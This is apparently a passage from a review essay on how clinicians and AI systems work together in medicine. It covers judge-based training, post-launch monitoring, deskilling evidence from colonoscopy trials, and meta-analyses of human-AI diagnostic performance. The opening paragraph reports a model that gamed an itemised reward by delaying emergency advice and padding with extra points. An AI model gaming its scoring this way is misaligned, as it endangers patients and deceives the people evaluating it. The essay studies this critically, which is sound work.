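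Training against a judge can also teach a system to exploit the scoring. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of medical consultations in which the reward added up points for separate items. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when researchers applied physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training. The study did not measure harm to patients. A team can cause the same problem without training if it tries many prompts and keeps the one that the judge scores highest.

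Several developers have trained clinical models on judges' scores and reported gains on benchmarks. In two reports, clinicians rated the results without knowing which system had produced them. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective comparison among these studies that isolated the effect of replacing clinicians' labels with a judge's. They recommend treating such systems as investigational in high-risk uses until independent trials support them. Developers can build a medical model with few clinician labels, but nobody has yet shown how this affects patients.

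### Finding failures after launch

A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists new patient populations, devices, coding systems and clinical practices among the causes. Failures after launch matter more because few products launch with evidence about patient outcomes. Lunde (2026) found in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

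Software can track accuracy, missing data and how often clinicians override a system, but clinicians can notice effects that nobody thought to measure. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* gives two examples: changed team dynamics and alert fatigue, where staff stop responding because they see too many warnings. Basic questions about monitoring also remain open. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, calls for research on questions such as which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when true outcomes are rare or known only late.

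Hospitals may not be using clinicians for this work in any organized way. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), the physician Yusuf Yesil describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's article does not name the review, so the finding is second-hand and it is unclear what counted as a "formal mechanism". A hospital may also monitor a tool without mentioning it in a paper. Still, the result fits the gap that Evans and colleagues found in the guidance.

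*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one exception, an AI agent inside an electronic health record. Its operators combined rubric checks, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring. The researchers agree that working examples are rare, and they knew of no earlier published system that combined all three with controlled experiments and cost tracking.

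*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations between therapy sessions. Clinicians could not keep reviewing every message, and fatigue would cause errors, while occasional unplanned review would probably miss important kinds of failure. The paper recommends checking whether reviewers' findings change the system, including its decision thresholds and replies, and whether automated and human evaluations increasingly agree. Growing agreement is an ambiguous sign, however, because it also occurs when the humans stop checking.

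### When approvals become training data

Suppose software prepares 1,000 prescription renewals, and 50 of them should not go out because a test is overdue or the patient has a new symptom. If careful doctors reject 40 of the 50, the records contain 960 approvals, 10 of them wrong, and the software appears to agree with doctors 96% of the time. If rushed doctors reject only five, the records contain 995 approvals, 45 of them wrong, and agreement rises to 99.5% even though the software has not improved.

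If the developer trains the next version on these records, it will learn from the 45 wrong approvals that overdue tests don't matter. The doctors, seeing 99.5% agreement, will also have less reason to check. Such contaminated feedback is a particular danger for co-evolution.

Evidence supports parts of this mechanism. For *Redefining intelligence*, van Voorst (2025) observed staff at work in four hospitals. In one of her two cases, doctors truly collaborated with the algorithm to reach decisions. In the other, the staff who formally oversaw the AI trusted it naively, did not understand how it worked and did little to scrutinise it. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. The last step, in which a hospital's careless approvals make a later version of the AI worse, is an inference from these findings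 and from what happens when systems train on a lenient AI judge.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping routine approvals separate from deliberate labels. Some clinicians could assess a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, including cases that nobody had flagged and cases where the doctor and the software had agreed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend these checks for AI judges, but the checks suit human approvers equally well. The researchers also advise testing a changed system on a sealed set of cases that were not used in its development. This work takes far less of clinicians' time than approving every output, but requires their full attention.

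### Deciding what to change

Once a team has found a failure, it has to think of remedies and test them. AI is already good at much of this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert proposed experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and used the results of each to plan the next. The study measured how much computing time they needed to reach a given score.

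Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The strongest experts were still better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the human submissions.

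A hospital could plausibly use such a system to improve a sepsis alert, which warns staff that an infection may be turning life-threatening. The hospital would first have to specify how to score the alert. A more sensitive alert catches more patients early but also interrupts nurses with more false alarms, so the score must reflect how many extra false alarms are acceptable to catch one more patient early. *TasteVal* does not test whether AI can set that number, because the researchers supplied both the problem and the score. They say that picking problems worth solving is an important part of research judgement that they did not measure.

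The researchers withheld the scoring method in four of the tasks. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models responded by building their own tests. Their situation was still easier than the hospital's, because a correct score existed and they only had to guess it. The sepsis alert has no exchange rate to discover until people settle on one.

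Other evidence bears more directly on whether AI can choose research problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment of four leading AI companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Both findings could soon be out of date, because AI's experimental skill has improved so quickly. But even if a model could predict experts' preferences perfectly, a hospital would still have to decide whose preferences to follow.

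### Technical work and choices of value

A change to a medical AI can improve one thing that patients need and worsen another. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to an AI judge, and by 13.1 points according to a second judge. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Better measurement can make these figures more precise, but it cannot establish how many correct diagnoses are worth giving up for fewer overconfident ones.

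This suggests dividing the work into technical contributions and value choices. A contribution is technical if people who want the same result could settle a disagreement about it with evidence. It is a value choice if people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree because they want different things. Most stages of development involve both.

| Stage | Technical work that software can take over | Choice that someone must own |
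|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Searching records for unmet needs and drafting questions | Which patients' needs come first |
| Labelling data | Extracting facts and applying a definition | Which borderline cases to treat as disease |
| Writing the standard | Drafting criteria and checking them against guidelines | How much each criterion should count |
| Grading outputs | Applying explicit criteria to many cases | How many missed errors are acceptable |
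| Finding failures | Tracking accuracy, overrides and outcomes | Which harms justify stopping the system |
| Deciding what to change | Designing and running experiments | Which benefit to give up for another |

Clinicians still do some of the technical work. They remain the best available source of independent labels for many tasks, and they catch omissions that AI judges miss. But these advantages may not last as AI improves, and the HealthBench results show how quickly such an advantage can disappear. Developers who need clinicians only for technical reasons will probably need fewer of them.

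Software does not take over value judgements in the same way, even if it drafts the options and predicts their consequences. If nobody makes these judgements deliberately, the system still reflects one, as it did when developers used cost as a proxy for illness. A later section discusses whether there are moral reasons for a human to make them. Clinicians need not make them alone. Agyei argues that responsibility for designing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear, and proposes assigning it across a system's whole life. For the sepsis alert, a named person or committee would set the acceptable number of false alarms, hear from the nurses and patients affected, and have the power to switch the alert off.

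## Do clinicians gain or lose skill by working with AI?

Co-evolution requires clinicians to improve along with the software. In Krinkin and colleagues' limb-movement example, the neurologists would gain a new concept of the disease as well as a better tool. Many physicians share this hope. Bouabida, Chaves and Anane (2026) write in *The augmented physician* that the physician who works with AI "is not diminished but amplified". However, their evidence is mostly about workload. They cite a study of 263 physicians in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. Less exhausted doctors may well do better work, but lower burnout does not show that they have learned anything.

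To measure learning, researchers have to test clinicians on comparable cases with the AI switched off. A good result with the AI on does not show that clinicians have learned because, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, it may come from sound reasoning, good advice or errors that cancel out.

Besides deskilling and never-skilling, AI could harm clinicians' skills through mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's errors and repeat them when working without it.

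### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

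Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

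Clinicians found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were busier or more tired. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas.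 The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Another result in the paper makes these explanations more plausible. On days with AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before they had AI. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had lowered detection on all days.

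Critics also point to the study's other measures, but this objection is not very strong. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. However, adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a proportional drop about as large as the one in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a substantial change.

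Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill within three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Either cause is equally bad for a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a doctor can probably correct a habit faster than relearn a skill. The Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study.

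### Later studies have not found the same fall

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies tested for deskilling and did not find it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

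| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards, they performed neither better nor worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage. For them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, so a moderate loss is still possible. The 31% loss estimated in the Polish study lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different things.

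Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital that also used AI and unaided colonoscopy side by side, with the software installed in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. Ordinary experience over three years might have hidden some loss, but this result makes it unlikely that switching between the two ways of working always harms doctors' unaided performance.

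A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. If distraction is the reason, the adenoma detection rate can look good while doctors get worse at finding large adenomas and cancers.

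Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost skill through exposure to it. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals and clinics, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), counts against this as a general explanation. Detection was higher at 42 randomly selected facilities that had received the software than at 97 control facilities, where different doctors worked.

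On balance, the Polish result is a reasonable warning, but the evidence does not establish that AI deskills experienced colonoscopists.

### Experiments on the three kinds of skill loss

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several randomized experiments from outside medicine. In mathematics and reading, people who had briefly used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they had to continue without it. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect could have been a temporary drop in effort rather than deskilling. In another experiment, AI helped people while they used it, and the researchers detected no later loss of skill.

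The evidence for never-skilling is somewhat better. Shen and Tamkin gave some programmers, chosen at random, access to AI while they worked with an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI mastered less of the library than those without it. How they used the AI also seemed to matter, although the experiment was not designed to prove that.

In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' adjusted detection rate hardly changed between their first and last colonoscopies, which were about 17 months apart on average. The AI may have held back their learning, or they may have already reached a plateau. To find out, researchers would need a similar group of trainees who never used AI.

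The clearest experiment on mis-skilling comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute. Participants classified images in a simulated medical task, some with advice from an AI that made systematic errors. When the advice stopped, those who had received it kept making the same errors. The task was artificial and the participants had no medical training, so experienced doctors may be harder to mislead.

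Mis-skilling is especially dangerous for co-evolution because a doctor who has learned the AI's error will confidently label new cases in the same wrong way, and her labels may carry the error into the next version's training data. A doctor who has only lost a skill may know that she is unsure.

### When people keep what they learned

Some trainees who practise with AI still perform better once it is removed. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which trainees used a surgical robot to sew up wounds in kidneys outside the body. For one group, an AI displayed the path that an expert's instrument would follow. Both groups also took three tests without guidance. The guided group did better on these tests, including on six key measures in the final one.

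The AI in this experiment showed trainees the expert's path, but they had to make every movement themselves, and the unguided sessions tested whether they could do it from memory. Detection software in colonoscopy, by contrast, does part of the searching that a trainee is supposed to practise. A tool that writes a programmer's code can take over even more of the task.

Other encouraging results are harder to interpret. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists learned to recognize cleft lip and palate on scans of unborn babies. Those who trained with AI detected 86% to 90% of the clefts over four rounds of examination, compared with 77% to 83% for those who trained conventionally. But the paper attributes their more consistent answers to the AI's assistance, so the scores may partly reflect the software's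 skill. An article in JMIR mentions radiology residents whose error rates fell after they had read X-rays with AI. In the same article, medical educator Laurah Turner warns against comparing this result with the colonoscopy study because the two differed in specialty, participants and design.

Ong and colleagues recommend that trainees learn to reason independently before they get access to AI, and suggest that hospitals might withhold it until trainees have basic clinical competence. This would protect against never-skilling, but not against losing skills later. To prevent that loss, van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly practise with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. Simulation lets them practise without depriving patients of a helpful tool. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian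 study, says in Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Few studies measure learning on both sides

Advocates of co-evolution expect the human and the machine to keep learning from each other, which is a stronger claim than that AI can teach. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed 77 papers on such mutual learning, many about robots. Only two reported learning rates as a measure of performance, though a few others listed some kind of learning outcome. Far more reported effectiveness (24 papers) or efficiency (15), but a team can do well on these measures even if neither member has learned anything lasting.

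The studies were also small. Fifteen had fewer than ten participants and 23 reported none, often because they only presented a concept. The review includes two papers by Krinkin's group, neither of which has participants or a measure of team performance. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, and Kumar and colleagues call for longer-term studies.

A proper test in medicine would measure how clinicians perform without the AI, and how the AI performs on cases it had never seen, at the start and again many months later. It would also need a comparison group whose AI stayed the same. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the clinicians had learned from a changing AI or just from more experience.

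### Why a supervisor needs the skill

Plans to have clinicians supervise AI usually assume that they can recognize its mistakes. If colonoscopy software marks a harmless fold of the bowel, the doctor can see the mark and reject it. But if the software misses a growth, she will find it only if she is searching for herself, which the software encourages her to stop doing. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was on. They fear that doctors will wait for the software's marks and miss whatever it does not detect.

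*Ontological deskilling* surveys literature describing how clinicians who move from doing a task to monitoring it have fewer chances to practise and to correct themselves. A rule that a doctor must approve every AI output may therefore gradually weaken the skill that makes her approval useful. This problem is separate from automation bias, in which even a fully skilled doctor may accept a wrong answer.

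A supervisor does not always need the same skill as the machine, because there may be an independent way to check its answer. For example, a biopsy can show that a growth is harmless, whether a clinician or the AI spotted it. But a growth that nobody spotted cannot be checked this way, and it may be discovered only years later as a cancer.

### Which skills can clinicians afford to lose?

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their letter, they claim that the Polish study shows this already happening, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

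There is still a good general argument for letting some skills go. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes how people once feared that calculators would ruin schoolchildren's mathematics. Schools adapted by preserving core skills and emphasising reasoning more. The physician Samir Grover thinks it is inefficient to insist that people do something by hand when a safe, regulated, automated alternative exists. He would give up some skills and maintain others at the level needed for safety.

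This reply holds for a skill if the machine performs the task reliably on the patients it will see, and if someone can detect its failures without using the lost skill. Patients must also be able to wait during a breakdown, or the hospital must have a backup, and clinicians must not need the skill for their other work. Calculating a drug dose comes close to meeting these conditions, since a second program can repeat the calculation and a pharmacist can notice an absurd result. Recognizing sepsis does not, because a patient may die while the hospital recovers from a cyberattack. Searching the bowel for growths meets only some of the conditions, because most colonoscopies can wait a few days but someone still has to notice what the software misses.

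Even where a skill must survive, not every clinician has to keep it. Directing an AI system takes fewer skilled people than approving each of its outputs. A hospital could have a small group of doctors who regularly work without AI and who assess random samples of cases to find the AI's errors. They would also have to train their successors to work without AI, since a trainee who has always had the software cannot independently judge what it overlooks.

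## Do doctors and AI together do better than either alone?

Doctors can keep all their skills and still fail to improve on an AI's answers. To find out whether they do improve on them, researchers have to measure how well doctors alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on comparable cases. Complementarity means the pair performs better than either alone.

Many medical studies of clinicians working with AI don't report how the AI performs alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 67 compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Only 36 of those 67 also reported the AI's performance by itself. About 86% of the 140 studies reported some benefit, but mostly compared with people working without AI, so this figure is weak evidence that the combination does better than either alone.

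### Experiments across many fields

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. Each experiment measured how well humans alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and their participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small online tasks.

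To compare such different tasks, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart.

Human–AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair's score would be higher than about 74% of scores from humans alone, but only about 41% of scores from whichever was better alone.

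The result depended on which was stronger alone. When humans outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed humans, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both outcomes using the same design for different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%. With the AI's advice they reached 69%, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers.

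In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that others reject too many of its right answers and accept too many of its wrong ones. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

The results also depended on the type of task. When pairs had to choose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but this estimate is based on only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance. Most diagnosis is more like choosing than creating, while writing a treatment plan involves some of both.

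The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies, extract the data and combine the results. By October 26, 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers. Human–AI pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed. Still, the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies, so the first result is unlikely to be specific to older AI.

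### Reviews of medical studies

The medical reviews agree with this, though their scope is limited. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, by Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings (abstract posted on the HIFA forum by Richard Fitton, 2025). AI improved clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as one would expect if AI mostly supplies knowledge that senior clinicians already have.

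For large language models, the evidence was still thin in mid-2025. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a model. Only two had diagnostic accuracy results that could be combined. Clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is close to useless. Two other results, on scores for diagnosis and management, gave a more precise average gain of 4.88 percentage points, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Using AI did not save time overall. In studies of medical documentation, it improved writing quality, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%.

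### The early randomized trials

Much of the debate about doctors and language models comes from three early trials, which tested GPT-4 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Those models are now several generations old. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the trials' results together with those of later studies.

| Trial | Task | Physicians | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone |
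|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management decisions on five written cases | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Ten most likely diagnoses for 302 published cases | 20 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The first two rows show percentage scores on a marking scheme. The third shows the percentage of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the ten listed, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

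In all three trials, physicians working with AI scored between physicians alone and AI alone. The 2024 result attracted the most attention because physicians with access to GPT-4 hardly improved. However, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial could not exclude a modest benefit, since the confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4's lead over physicians without AI was also uncertain, at 16 points with an interval from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues thought the physicians might have written poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test any of these explanations.

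The other two trials are more favourable to working together. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone, although Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI CONSILIUM* that they took longer than physicians without it. In the trial by McDuff's team, specialists graded the lists of diagnoses without knowing whether the physician had used any tool, so the improvement cannot come from graders who favoured AI. An early version of the paper, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), describes this grading. Yet the physicians in both trials added nothing measurable to what the AI could do without them.

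### AI as a first or second opinion

If the doctors in the 2024 trial failed to make good use of GPT-4, a better way of working together might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested this with 70 physicians, using the same six cases and marking scheme. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions rather than retraining it. It had to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, comment on where they disagreed, and invite discussion.

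Physicians were randomly assigned either to see the AI's opinion first or to write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, with the option to revise them afterwards. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources such as search engines and reference works, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The design clearly helped. Physicians without AI scored almost the same as in the 2024 trial, but this time those with AI improved by 7 to 10 points. Neither group of physicians with AI outscored the AI alone. The difference between the pairs and the AI was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they performed equally well, because the AI's score is based on only 30 responses.

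Whether physicians saw the AI's opinion first or second made little difference to their overall score. However, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient's care.

Doctors in the second-opinion group answered each case before seeing the AI's advice, so their scores before and after can be compared. Scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Doctors did not seem to notice that the advice could make their answers worse. In both groups, at least 96% agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

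The physician's answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers while forming its own. A doctor who shares her diagnoses before asking the AI for a second opinion may therefore mistake a repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation.

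### The NOHARM study

A later trial used a much stronger model and cases closer to what doctors ask in practice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They have since added newer models and a randomized trial.

The benchmark has ten cases from each of ten specialties, along with 1,000 variants in which only irrelevant details differ. For every case, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad things a doctor might do, and condensed the suggestions into a total of 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm), with 4 to 6 for actions whose benefit is uncertain.

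In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to hold the dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines.

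The score for each plan combines two quantities. Precision is the share of its recommendations that the specialists considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it included. In both, a moderate harm counts eight times as much as a mild one, and a severe harm 24 times as much. The final score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

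A short plan can score badly even if nearly everything in it is right. For example, a plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 would score 0.64.

Among 20 recent language models and four tools that search medical sources before answering, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases. The four search-based tools made the fewest errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who checks the AI's recommendations one by one will not find omissions, because every recommendation on the list may be sound. These figures are ratings of what could happen if somebody followed the advice exactly, and no patients were involved.

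In April 2026, the researchers recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Every physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between them could not explain the result.

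Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Many made little use of the assistant. In the 222 cases where a physician messaged it at all, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and physicians who sent more did not write better plans. Those who used AI scored considerably higher than those who did not, although they may have been better doctors or had easier cases.

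The researchers then compared the chats with the plans. GPT-5.4 had suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians left out, and the physicians had thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' original plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

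This suggests that the two had complementary knowledge, but there are reasons for caution. GPT-5.4 was judged "as used", on the advice it gave in response to whatever the physicians typed. With a full description of the case and better instructions, it might have given a more complete answer by itself. The score also favours long lists, since adding a second person's ideas to a plan can raise its recall but never lower it, though bad ideas would lower its precision. The automatic grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing them down.

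The calculation assumes that the physician accepts everything the AI recommends, so she contributes only the suggestions she came up with herself, and nothing by checking the AI's. The trial therefore gives a reason to have a doctor work on the case, but not much reason to have her decide which of the AI's suggestions to keep.

### When combinations beat both

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI complement each other in diagnosis comes from a study in which no doctor saw the AI's answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They gave the same cases to five language models and used an algorithm to combine the models' answers with the 40,762 answers physicians had already given on the platform.

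The algorithm first translates each diagnosis into a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease count as the same answer. A diagnosis then gets one point for each list where it is first, half a point where it is second, a third of a point where it is third, and so on. The algorithm also gives more weight to sources that were more accurate on other cases. Suppose a doctor and a model have equal weight. The doctor lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, while the model lists heart failure first and a blood clot in the lung second. The blood clot gets 1.5 points, heart failure 1 and pneumonia 0.5, so the combined answer is a blood clot.

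Adding a single physician's answers improved the accuracy of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. This worked because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the AI left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so correct diagnoses accumulated points while the points for errors were spread across different diagnoses.

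It is unclear how much of this would hold today. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and physicians improved the best of the five the least. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over the very common ones that doctors mostly see. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit for clinical practice. Still, their result shows that a weaker partner can sometimes improve a stronger one.

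Human input can also help when the AI gives the final answer. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Lam and colleagues reported testing five models and a group of resident physicians on 35 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The residents improved after they saw the best model's list of diagnoses. The models also improved when given the residents' lists, but reliably only when the lists of several residents were pooled. A single resident's list sometimes made a model worse, much as single physicians had swayed GPT-4 in Everett's trial.

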